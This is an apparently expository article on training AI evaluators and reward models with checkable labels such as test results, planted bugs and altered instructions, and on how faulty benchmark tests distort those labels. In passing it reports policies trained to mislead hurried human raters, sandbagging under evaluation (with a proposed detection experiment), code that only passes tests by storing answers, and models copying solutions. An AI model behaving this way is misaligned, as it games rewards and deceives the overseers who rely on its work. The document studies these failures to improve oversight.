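# Training AI evaluators on questions with known answers to judge questions without them

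## What evaluators are and why labels are hard to get

An evaluator is an AI model that judges the work of another model. It takes in a task and an attempt at the task, and returns a verdict, a score or written criticism. An evaluator that writes criticism is called a critic. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Researchers often use "verifier", "reward model", "grader" and "judge" interchangeably.

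Training an evaluator requires examples paired with correct answers, called labels. Reliable labels are scarce for qualities that people have to judge, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a design is sensible. Developers therefore train evaluators on questions whose answers they can compute or set in advance, and hope the skill carries over to questions that require judgment.

Suppose an evaluator reads a software patch, a proposed set of changes to a program, without running it. The developer wants to know whether the maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the project, would accept the patch. This is the target question, the subjective question the evaluator is ultimately meant to answer, and no program can settle it. Training replaces it with a proxy question, such as whether the patch passes test T, a short program that runs the patched code and compares its behaviour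 with the intended behaviour. Anyone can settle this question by running T. T is a checker, meaning a program or procedure that settles a question without judgement, and its result is the known label. A known label can also come from how someone built the example. For instance, a person who plants a bug in a working program knows that the result is faulty. If training on proxy questions makes the evaluator better at target questions, that improvement is called transfer.

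### What evaluators are for

In the simplest use of an evaluator, the policy makes several attempts at a task, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. One coding model's success rate rose from 51.6% to 62.0% when an evaluator picked from 32 attempts at each problem. Developers can also use an evaluator's scores to filter training data. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, scored 16,000 recorded attempts at coding tasks and kept the 4,000 with the highest scores. A model trained on those did better than one trained on all 16,000.

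Evaluators also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy (the model being trained) makes an attempt without a correct answer to copy, an evaluator gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights to make similar attempts more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever is rewarded, whether or not the developer intended it. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the reward model then scores the policy's attempts during training.

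An evaluator must meet a higher standard to serve as a training reward than to pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two evaluators that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt (gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points). When used as a reward, one supported steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. They attribute this to the fact that picking depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score. The evaluator therefore has to separate good attempts from bad ones across the whole range of scores, and attempts scored 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of early, small-scale evaluators, but it is reason enough not to assume that an evaluator that does one job well will do the other well.

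A person can also make the decision with the evaluator's help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems, and missed problems of interpretation and context. Their reviews are useful to a human reviewer, but the problems they missed are also the ones for which labels are hardest to get.

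### Why not just ask experts?

The most straightforward way to train an evaluator is to have experts judge a large amount of work and train it on their judgements. The most visible obstacle is the amount of expert time this takes. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work without knowing which came from an AI model and which from a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so measuring a single model with nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks takes roughly 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

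Training takes far more labels than measurement does. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied what they call "fuzzy" tasks, which nobody can verify easily and objectively. Their tasks were writing short stories and planning alignment research. Training directly on expert scores gave strong gains but took on the order of 100,000 scored samples, and the "expert" was a stronger AI model standing in for a human. If a human spent an hour on each sample, the scoring would take nearly fifty working years. This is a rough figure, since a short story takes less time to judge than a legal memo. A developer also cannot collect the labels once and keep reusing them, because the policy changes as it trains and its new outputs need new judgements. Much of Ye and Benton's work is about reducing the number of expert labels needed.

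Experts also disagree with each other, which makes their labels an imprecise standard for judging an evaluator. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. On that measure the experts averaged 71% agreement with each other, where two graders choosing win or loss at random would average 50%. An automated grader reached 66% agreement with the experts, which is close to human performance in the sense that the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often. When an evaluator and a single expert differ, nobody can tell from that one label which of them is wrong. Averaging the labels of several experts helps, but it multiplies the cost.

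Adding more raters does not fix errors that the raters share. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found on average 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper, and short training courses helped only modestly. Training a policy against such judgement can increase the raters' error rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them write and run tests. The students were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers then trained the policy with a reward that imitated such raters by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest available tests. After this training, the students approved the policy's programs more often, by 14 percentage points, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct, and the students'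 error rate rose to 46%. In a reading task with two possible answers and a three-minute limit, one version of the training raised the error rate from 43% to 59%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The correct answers in the reading task came from people working without a time limit, so the result is about hurried raters. But large labelling budgets usually pay for hurried rating, and the raters' errors tend to favour work that looks right.

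Labels that show where a piece of reasoning goes wrong are even harder to get than labels that show only whether it does. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions with expert notes on their errors. In the medical set, annotators marked only 222 of 319 samples as unambiguous and ready to use.

### Letting a checker set the label

Where a checker exists, it can replace the rater. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is reinforcement learning in which a checker sets the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released language model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward *v*(*x*, *y*) is a fixed number α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average of

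*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. The developers set α to 10 and used about 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems with stored answers and instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6. Its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8, so most of the gain was on tasks similar to those that had checkers.

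An evaluator can learn the same way. Its answer is a verdict on someone else's work, and it receives the reward when that verdict matches the known label.

The checker for a code patch is a test suite. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives the usual rule. Some tests reproduce the bug, and must fail before the patch and pass after it. Others cover what already worked, and must keep passing. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fails one test gets the same reward as an empty file.

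Tests settle the proxy question, but running them takes a lot of resources, which is the main reason to train a model to predict their results. Each project needs its own software environment with the right versions of everything it depends on, and many private or old codebases have no usable tests. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) identifies supervision, rather than a lack of data, as the bottleneck. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) likewise presents judging patches without running them as a less resource-intensive source of feedback for training. It also reports that a strong model still makes mistakes at this task by assuming what a function does without tracing it, or by guessing from the function's name when the source code is unavailable.

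*Dockerless* (Zeng and colleagues) labelled patches for 3,700 software issues by running tests, then trained an evaluator to reach the same verdicts by searching and reading the code. Given one patch that passes and one that fails, the evaluator scored the passing patch higher 81% of the time on one benchmark and 72% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. It outperformed every model it was compared with. As a reward for training a policy, it did nearly as well as real tests, but this is less impressive because neither reward added much. The policy already solved 60.6% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before this stage. Training with the evaluator's reward raised that to 62.0%, or seven more problems, and training with real tests raised it to 62.4%, or nine more.

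Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about maintainers. The evaluator is given a reference patch, a known good solution that a maintainer reviewing new work seldom has. Tests also supply both the training labels and the final score. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to imitate a checker, but it does not address the target question.

### Some history: 2021 and 2022

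The idea predates the name RLVR. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained an evaluator on it. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each correct or incorrect based only on its final number. For each new problem, the evaluator ranked 100 solutions and returned the one it ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

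The researchers acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct. Small evaluators also judged a larger model's solutions surprisingly well, which made the researchers suspect that the evaluators relied more on coarse rules of thumb than on thorough checking. Ranking more candidates improved performance only up to about 400. Beyond that, performance began to fall, presumably because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the evaluator scores highly.

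A year later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the criticism found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critics for summaries learned from human demonstrations, but the researchers also built four artificial tasks on which a program could verify both the answer and the criticism. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers and the critic identifies a wrong digit in the sum. They trained separate models for these tasks, so the work does not show whether practice at finding wrong digits makes a better critic of prose. Both lines of work continued, with OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic for code, and with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose reward came partly from a critic.

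### Two bets

Training an evaluator on tests to learn about maintainers' judgments relies on two assumptions that are easy to confuse.

One assumption is that the proxy matches the target, meaning that the maintainer would accept most patches that pass the test. Whether this is true depends on the tests and the maintainer, not on the evaluator. It fails for a patch that passes but that the maintainer would still send back, for example because it duplicates code already in the project.

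Human review comments give some idea of what tests leave out. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines comments on agent instruction files, which contain directions for coding agents working in a project. About a quarter of the human reviewers' comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments, and 19% of the AI reviewers' comments were about formatting. When three AI reviewers received the same changes and the full project, the best of them raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that humans had raised. The scoring was strict, and instruction files are prose with no tests behind them, so AI reviewers may do better on patches. Still, human reviewers often object that something is missing, and a test suite can detect an omission only if someone thought to write a test for it.

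The other assumption is that a model that gets better at predicting test results also gets better at judging what the maintainer would do. This can fail even when the tests are excellent. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that evaluators that do not run the code are sometimes sensitive to surface cues such as style. An evaluator that had learned to rely on such cues could predict test results fairly well but be no help on any other question.

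Training an evaluator on questions with known answers can help it judge other questions even when the answers to the two are unrelated. For example, practice at judging solutions to school mathematics problems might teach a model to check each step before giving a verdict. That habit could help it review a software patch, even though the answer to a mathematics problem has no bearing on what a project's maintainer wants.

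Which bet a developer relies on depends on what they ask the finished evaluator. If they ask whether the patch passes and treat "yes" as "acceptable", they rely entirely on the proxy standing for the target. If they ask directly what the maintainer would do, they rely mainly on transfer, and a poor proxy does harm only to the extent that training has taught the model to treat the two questions as one. Checking either bet requires some real maintainers' verdicts. The first check needs verdicts on patches with known test results, and the second needs them on patches that the same evaluator judged before and after training. Expert labels therefore remain necessary, though a check can use far fewer of them than training would need.

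## Framing questions whose answers are known

Even with a checker, the developer still has to decide what to ask the evaluator, and one program with a few tests can supply many different questions. Take a Python function that should return the last *n* items of a list:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

Three tests run the function on the list [4, 7, 9]. Test 1 sets *n* to 2 and requires [7, 9]. Test 2 sets *n* to 0 and requires an empty list. Test 3 sets *n* to 5 and requires the whole list, because there are only three items. The expression `items[-n:]` takes everything from *n* places before the end onward, which gives the right result in tests 1 and 3. But when *n* is 0, −*n* is also 0, so the slice starts at the beginning of the list, the function returns all three items, and test 2 fails. Starting at `max(0, len(items) - n)` instead makes all three tests pass.

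| Question for the evaluator | Known label | What answering it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does test 2 pass? | No | Tracing one call |
| What does the function return when *n* is 0? | [4, 7, 9] | Tracing one call to its exact result |
| Does the function pass all three tests? | No | Tracing three calls |
| Which version is correct, the original or the corrected one? | The corrected one | Finding where the two differ and which is right there |
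| Someone removed the `max` from the corrected version. Where is the flaw? | The start of the slice, which goes negative when *n* is larger than the list | Searching for a fault |
| Which answers the request for the last *n* items, the corrected version or `items[:n]`? | The corrected one | Checking an answer against the request |

Running the code answers most of these questions. The labels for the ones about the missing `max` and about `items[:n]` are known from how someone built the example. None of the questions is about whether a maintainer would want the function.

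### Predicting test results

Once a working copy of the project exists, running a test once gives the label for a question about its result. Answering such a question mostly requires tracing what the code does without running it.

In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked a critic about one test at a time. The critic judged patches that coding agents had written for 300 real issues in Python projects. It received a patch, the full text of each function the patch changed, and the code of one test that the agent had never seen, and predicted whether the test would pass. A patch counted as a success only if the critic expected all the unseen tests to pass. The critic was Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, which the researchers prompted but did not train.

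The critic predicted 84.8% of individual test results correctly, and 71.4% of results for whole patches. (The paper's abstract gives 84.8% as the figure for whole patches, but its detailed results do not.) About 85% of the tests passed, so a critic that always answered "pass" would have scored about the same. This critic recognised only 8% of the failing tests, or 10% once the researchers counted its low-confidence predictions on long tests as failures. For whole patches, the reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 69% were successes, so always answering "success" would have scored about 69%. The experiment gives little evidence that this critic could tell a failing patch from a passing one, though newer models would probably do better.

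*RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin et al., 2026) trains models to judge new tests instead of patches. The evaluator reads a source file, its existing tests and one proposed test, and answers three questions: whether the tests still compile and run with the new one added, whether the new test raises coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests execute), and whether it raises the mutation kill rate. To measure the kill rate, a tool makes small deliberate changes to the program, called mutants, and a test kills a mutant by failing on it. For example, a mutant of `last_n` that used `items[n:]` would return [9] where test 1 requires [7, 9], so test 1 would kill it. Predicting kills is closer to a reviewer's concerns than predicting passes, because it means judging whether a test would detect a mistake.

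The dataset contains 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go, labelled by running the code. Training raised the average F1 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of the best model, which had 7 billion parameters, from 0.59 to 0.69. It did best on coverage (0.76) and worst on mutants (0.63). On tests that newer models had written for other projects, eight of its nine scores were between 0.54 and 0.60.

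The researchers also used the evaluator to estimate what share of each model's tests were useful, meaning that they ran and raised either coverage or the kill rate. For GPT-5, the estimate of 33% was close to the true share of 36%, but largely because two errors cancelled out. The evaluator estimated 41% for GPT-5's Go tests, where the true share was 67%, and 27% for its Java tests, where the true share was 7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate was 27% and the true share 8%. The method is clearly fast, since a larger model from the same project produced all its predictions in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days. The researchers have not tried any of these models as a reward.

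### Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one

A developer with a checker can also build pairs. The policy answers the same problem several times, the checker marks each answer, and the developer pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The evaluator has to pick the correct answer. This requires more sampling than a single-answer question does, because a problem that the policy always or never solves yields no pair.

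For *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues built such pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by comparing each final number with the answer key. They trained Llama 3 70B on judgements of these pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Overall accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.3%, and accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. Accuracy on the hard chat questions stayed at 59%. Training on mathematics pairs helped most where the test questions also had definite answers, with the surprising exception of safety questions, where accuracy rose ten points.

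An error is easier to find when the evaluator sees a pair of answers rather than one. The two versions of `last_n` differ in how they compute the start of the slice, so comparing them leads quickly to the case where *n* is 0. An evaluator that reads only the faulty version has to think of that case unaided, as maintainers usually do.

### Finding a planted flaw

Someone can also insert a mistake into good work on purpose, so that the label can give the flaw's location and description as well as a verdict. This makes planted flaws useful for training critics, which learn to search mostly sound work for errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT was trained partly on bugs that people had inserted into code.

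The time it takes to plant a bug depends on who or what plants it. A mutation tool makes thousands of changes in minutes, but they are mechanical, such as replacing a plus with a minus. A programmer may need much of an hour to plant one subtle, realistic bug. Language models fall somewhere in between. In RM-RF's data, 4,349 examples are tests that people wrote and language models then broke, with syntax errors, calls to things that do not exist, redundant logic or missing checks. A test that checks nothing is a valuable example because it runs and passes, so running it does not expose the fault.

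Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Bruches and colleagues report that their model had the most trouble with faulty tests generated by another model, and less with human-written tests that models had broken. The paper's discussion calls the faults in the generated tests intentional, but its description of the data presents them as ordinary failures. If they were ordinary failures, an evaluator's score on planted flaws will tend to overstate how well it finds the mistakes that a policy makes unprompted.

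### Answering an altered instruction

Checkers exist for code and mathematics but not for advice or essays. The main contribution of Wang and colleagues was a way to build a pair without a checker. They start with an instruction from a real user, and a model answers it normally. A model then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer may be good, but it responds to the wrong request, so the first should be the better response to the original instruction. In the table above, `items[:n]` is an example of the second kind of answer, because it would be right if the request were for the *first* n items.

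The way a pair is constructed determines its label, and making a pair takes two calls to a model. The researchers applied the method to 20,582 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose instructions that a model had classified as reasoning, because they expected these to be challenging. After five rounds of training, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human preference labels reached 87.0%. The gains were smaller on two sets of human judgements: accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The gain on RewardBench is therefore a poor measure of how much closer the evaluator came to human opinion.

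Using an answer to an altered instruction as the worse answer produced a better evaluator than asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. After one round of training, the evaluator scored 83.8% on RewardBench with altered instructions and 80.7% with deliberately bad answers. A deliberately bad answer is probably bad in obvious ways, so the evaluator can spot it without reading the instruction closely. With an altered instruction, both answers are competent, and the evaluator has to check which of them does what the user asked.

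The exercise trains evaluators to notice when an answer misses the point, but gives them little practice in telling an adequate essay from an excellent one. J1, a later evaluator, was trained on a mix of altered-instruction pairs and mathematics pairs with checked answers.

### Predicting the output of an experiment

The questions so far concern a piece of work, but a developer may also want to know about the model that produced it, for example whether it sandbags (deliberately performs worse when it appears to be under evaluation). *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a 2026 proposal from the AI research lab Transluce, would obtain known labels for such questions by writing each one as an experiment in Python. The program intervenes on a "subject model", such as by prompting it or training it further, then measures the effect and records chosen results as the labels. An evaluator, which Transluce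 calls an oversight assistant, learns to predict some of the results from the program's text and the other results. Transluce calls these programs Pythonic world models because the subject model is the world that the program acts on and measures.

The sandbagging program works as follows.

1. It starts from a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding tasks that could belong to a benchmark.
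2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The subject model answers each task twice, once under a heading that announces a safety evaluation and once without the heading.
4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rates the technical skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
5. The program subtracts the average rating with the heading from the average rating without it, and records whether the gap is more than 1.5. It also records the description of the tasks.

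Suppose the answers average 7.9 without the heading and 6.1 with it. The gap of 1.8 exceeds 1.5, so the program records "true". This run can supply two training questions. The evaluator can read the description and predict whether the gap exceeds 1.5, or it can read that the gap exceeded 1.5 and predict the description. An overseer cares about the second, backward version because they want to know in which situations the model sandbags. This version needs no new training method. Language models predict text from left to right, so the developer only has to put the result before the description in the training text.

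Many descriptions could correctly answer the backward question, and the label records only the one that was run. Over many runs, the evaluator should learn which descriptions are likely, but their likelihood depends on which ones the developer chose to try. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

This is a plan, and Transluce reports no results. It estimates that there are at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning, and that a model could turn each into about ten programs. Running those 100,000 programs on about 10,000 inputs each would give a billion training sequences, or roughly a trillion tokens. Transluce would start with about 10,000 sequences on single tasks, then train on about 100 tasks together to see whether training on one improves performance on the others. It would then move to millions of sequences. In *Oversight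 Foundation Models*, a talk from September, Steinhardt (2026) again presents such assistants as a promising response to the problem.

The full plan's billion runs would take a great deal of computing. One run of the sandbagging program needs 40 answers from the subject model and 40 ratings to produce a single true-or-false label, though many other programs would need less. Since the labels are facts about one subject model, a developer would presumably have to repeat much of the work for the next one.

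Transluce writes that this training data can never be "wrong", because the label is whatever the program printed. That holds for a program that computes, say, the average difference between a model's internal activity on two sets of prompts. The guarantee is weaker for the sandbagging program, whose label records that Qwen3-32B rated one set of answers at least 1.5 points higher than another. If Qwen3-32B favours long answers, and the heading makes the subject model more concise, the program will record sandbagging where there was no loss of skill. Rerunning the experiment with the same judge will give much the same label, apart from random variation near the threshold, but the label still depends on that judge's ratings, and an evaluator trained on it learns to predict them. Transluce's worked example of a later training stage uses a stronger judge for the final answer, which should catch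 some of the weaker judge's quirks but not any that the two share.

### What the evaluator may see

The wording of a question matters less than the material that comes with it. Consider what "does the function pass its tests?" requires in each of these cases:

- If the input includes the test results, the evaluator can copy the answer and learns nothing about code.
- If it includes the tests but not their results, the evaluator has to trace each call.
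- If it includes a correct version of the function, the evaluator can look for differences.
- If it includes only the function and a description of its purpose, the evaluator has to work out for itself that *n* = 0 is worth checking.

The evaluator must never see the results. Withholding the hidden tests and reference solution as well makes the question harder, but also more like the target question, since a maintainer usually has neither.

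Reference material makes a large difference to accuracy. The evaluator in *Agentic Code Reasoning* received the patch, a reference patch and the code of the tests, and its predictions matched the real results 80–87% of the time even when it answered in a single step without exploring the project. Yadavally and colleagues' critic judged 66% of patches correctly with a reference patch, and 35% with only the text of the issue. The reported figures imply that about 31% of the patches succeeded in both cases, and that the critic with only the issue text approved roughly nine patches in ten. The reference patch made the critic less lenient, but its score was still below the 69% it would have got by rejecting every patch. Their one-test-at-a-time method scored 71%, but the figures for it imply that 69% of patches succeeded instead of 31%, so its score can't be fairly compared with the other two.

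An evaluator may also get the record of how the policy reached its answer. Shum and colleagues gave their evaluator the full record of a coding agent's work on a problem and asked whether the result would pass the tests, yes or no. Only 12.5% of these records fit within a limit of 32,000 tokens, but all of them fit within 256,000. With the longer limit, the share of problems solved by the attempts the evaluator picked rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. The record helps with the proxy question, but the evaluator may come to rely on it, and a developer who later wants to judge a human contributor's patch will have no such record.

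A question can unintentionally reveal its label. The simplest case is the order of a pair, which Wang and colleagues randomised. Authorship is harder to hide, because a model's style remains in the code even when the author's name is removed. In the main groups of RM-RF's training data, about 89% of the model-written tests run correctly, compared with 43% of the human-written tests, because models had been used to insert errors into many of the human ones. An evaluator could therefore judge correctness well above chance just by recognising a model's style. To prevent this, the developer would have to plant errors in model-written tests as well, until authorship no longer predicted the label.

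Comments and names pose a similar problem, because they describe what code should do, which may differ from what it does. *PyINE*, a 2026 framework from the research organisation LawZero (St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues), addresses this with matched variants, in which language models rewrite a program's comments, documentation and inactive tests but leave its behaviour unchanged. The researchers have over 500,000 such variants. For `last_n`, a misleading variant might add the comment "returns an empty list when n is 0". The label for test 2 is still "no", so an evaluator that trusts the comment will get it wrong. This is better than deleting all comments, since a real reviewer has to read them and decide how far to believe them.

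### Difficulty, detail and balance

An evaluator learns little from questions it always answers correctly or from questions far beyond its ability. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements of each pair and trained the evaluator on one that reached the right verdict, dropping the pair if none did. As the evaluator improves, it can judge more of the hard pairs correctly, so more of them enter the training set. The results reflected this choice of difficulty, with accuracy rising from 59% to 84% on RewardBench's hard chat questions and slipping from 97.6% to 96.6% on the easy ones.

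With pairs, the developer can set the difficulty by choosing which wrong answer to put beside the correct one. An empty function is easy to tell from the corrected `last_n`. A harder wrong answer is `items[len(items) - n:]`, which fixes test 2 but breaks test 3, because when *n* is 5, the slice starts at −2 and returns only two items.

An evaluator is less likely to be right by accident when the question is more specific. Suppose it wrongly believes that `last_n` fails when *n* is larger than the list, and overlooks the case where *n* is 0. It will answer "no" to "does the function pass all three tests?" and receive full credit. Asking which test fails would expose the error, and asking what the function returns for *n* = 0 would make a lucky guess unlikely. St-Charles and colleagues go further by recording programs as they run, which gives labels for the value of a variable partway through,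 the branch the program took and any error it raised. They have nearly a million such records.

Asking "how much?" instead of "whether" also makes a question more specific. When Bruches and colleagues trained their model to predict the size of each change in coverage and kill rate, not just whether it was positive, its average score on familiar material fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, but eight of its nine scores on new projects rose. However, specific questions mainly give practice in tracing code. A maintainer's decision also depends on which cases matter and what is missing, and a question that names the case to examine gives no practice in judging either.

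The last choice is the balance of yes and no. If 85% of the answers are "yes", as with the tests that Yadavally and colleagues used, an evaluator can do well in training by approving nearly everything. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better". Zeng and colleagues capped the number of failing patches for each passing one. Shum and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the total amount of training data fixed and changing the mix. Their evaluator's score is

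*r* = exp(*l*_yes) / (exp(*l*_yes) + exp(*l*_no)),

where *l*_yes and *l*_no are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, so *r* works as an estimate of the chance that the attempt succeeded.

The evaluator's score differed from the real success rate by 0.08 on average when the training data had two successes for every failure, and by 0.35 when it had one success for every eight failures. The mix had much less effect on choosing the best of 32 attempts, with 62.0% of problems solved using the first mix and 60.2% using the second. An evaluator trained mostly on failures gives scores that are unreliable as probabilities but can still rank attempts fairly well, so the mix matters more when the score is used as a training reward than when it is used to choose the best attempt.

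A two-to-one mix of successful to failed attempts gave a lower average error than an even mix, whose error was 0.13. This was true even though the policy solved about 52% of the problems, so the even mix was closer to its own success rate. There were too few successful attempts to test higher ratios, so the best ratio may be above two to one.

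## Checking the labels and what they leave out

If the person who wrote the tests for `last_n` had forgotten test 2, which sets *n* to 0, the faulty version would pass the two remaining tests. A developer who treats "passes" as "correct" would then wrongly label it correct. If the tests were complete but the maintainer rejected the corrected version because it duplicates code already in the project, the label "correct" would still be right.

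Better tests would fix the wrong label, but the maintainer would still refuse. This refusal is an example of the proxy gap, which is disagreement between the correct answers to the proxy question and the target question.

If the proxy question is "does this patch pass test T?", the label is almost never wrong, because it records what happened when T ran. Errors arise when the developer uses the result to answer a broader question, "does this patch resolve the issue?" Most developers want the answer to the broader question, so "wrong label" here means a label that is wrong for that question.

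### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench judges a fix by running the tests that a project's developer added to confirm the original fix for the same issue. Tests written with one patch in mind can fail a different patch that works just as well.

The first large attempt to remove such problems was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable subset. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed.

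OpenAI's own later estimate was higher. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 82 problems (59.4%).

- In 49 problems, the tests required details of the implementation that the description did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A patch that does the same work under another name fails before any test runs.
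- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One original patch fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark describes only one.
- The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are likely to be in that group, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's range. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass, since a model would usually solve problems with such tests and they would not enter the sample.

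OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public problems and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged problem, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

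Nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter did not flag, so both counts leave out any faults it missed. The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Engineers gave this label more often than any other on 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents. AI agents can make an audit much cheaper, but this comparison suggests they are more likely than engineers to overlook missing tests.

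Unfair tests harm an evaluator's training data more than a few mislabelled patches would suggest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model recalled the parameter in its reasoning from the project's release notes. On a problem like that, the label mostly shows whether a patch resembles the original fix, so an evaluator trained on such labels will learn to look for that resemblance.

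### Tests that accept wrong work

To find tests that are too weak, an auditor has to look at patches that passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that the 30 highest-ranked coding agents had written and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

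Their method strengthens the tests in two stages. In the first, a program identifies the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and a language model writes tests for any of those lines that the existing tests don't run. But tests can run every line and still miss a bug. The body of `last_n` is a single line, so test 1 covers all of it and still misses the bug. So in the second stage, a model writes patches that contain a subtle mistake but pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is actually equivalent to the reference patch. If it is not, a model writes a new test to catch it. If it is equivalent but fails one of the new tests, a model loosens that test.

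One of the problems requires changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a non-text password.

The example also shows why the 19.8% figure is uncertain. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably object that the new test checks for something nobody asked for, which is the fault OpenAI found in 26 problems. Models wrote the new tests and decided which patches were equivalent. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be acceptable, and some of the surviving patches are probably still wrong. But the figure would have to be far too high for weak tests to be a minor problem.

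A policy can also produce work that does nothing except pass the tests, such as a version of `last_n` that returns stored answers for the three test inputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that older benchmarks for automatic program repair gave the tests to the repair tools, and that researchers call the resulting patches "overfitting". SWE-bench hides its tests, which prevents direct copying. Hidden tests can still shape a policy if they set its reward, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training on two simple tests made faulty programs harder for people to spot.

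The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copying makes the benchmark unreliable as a measure of the model, but an evaluator can still learn from the label, because a copied patch that fixes the issue is a correct patch.

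### Tests that fail at random

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. OpenAI mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail depending on the operating system or the version of Python. Others depend on timing, network access or random numbers.

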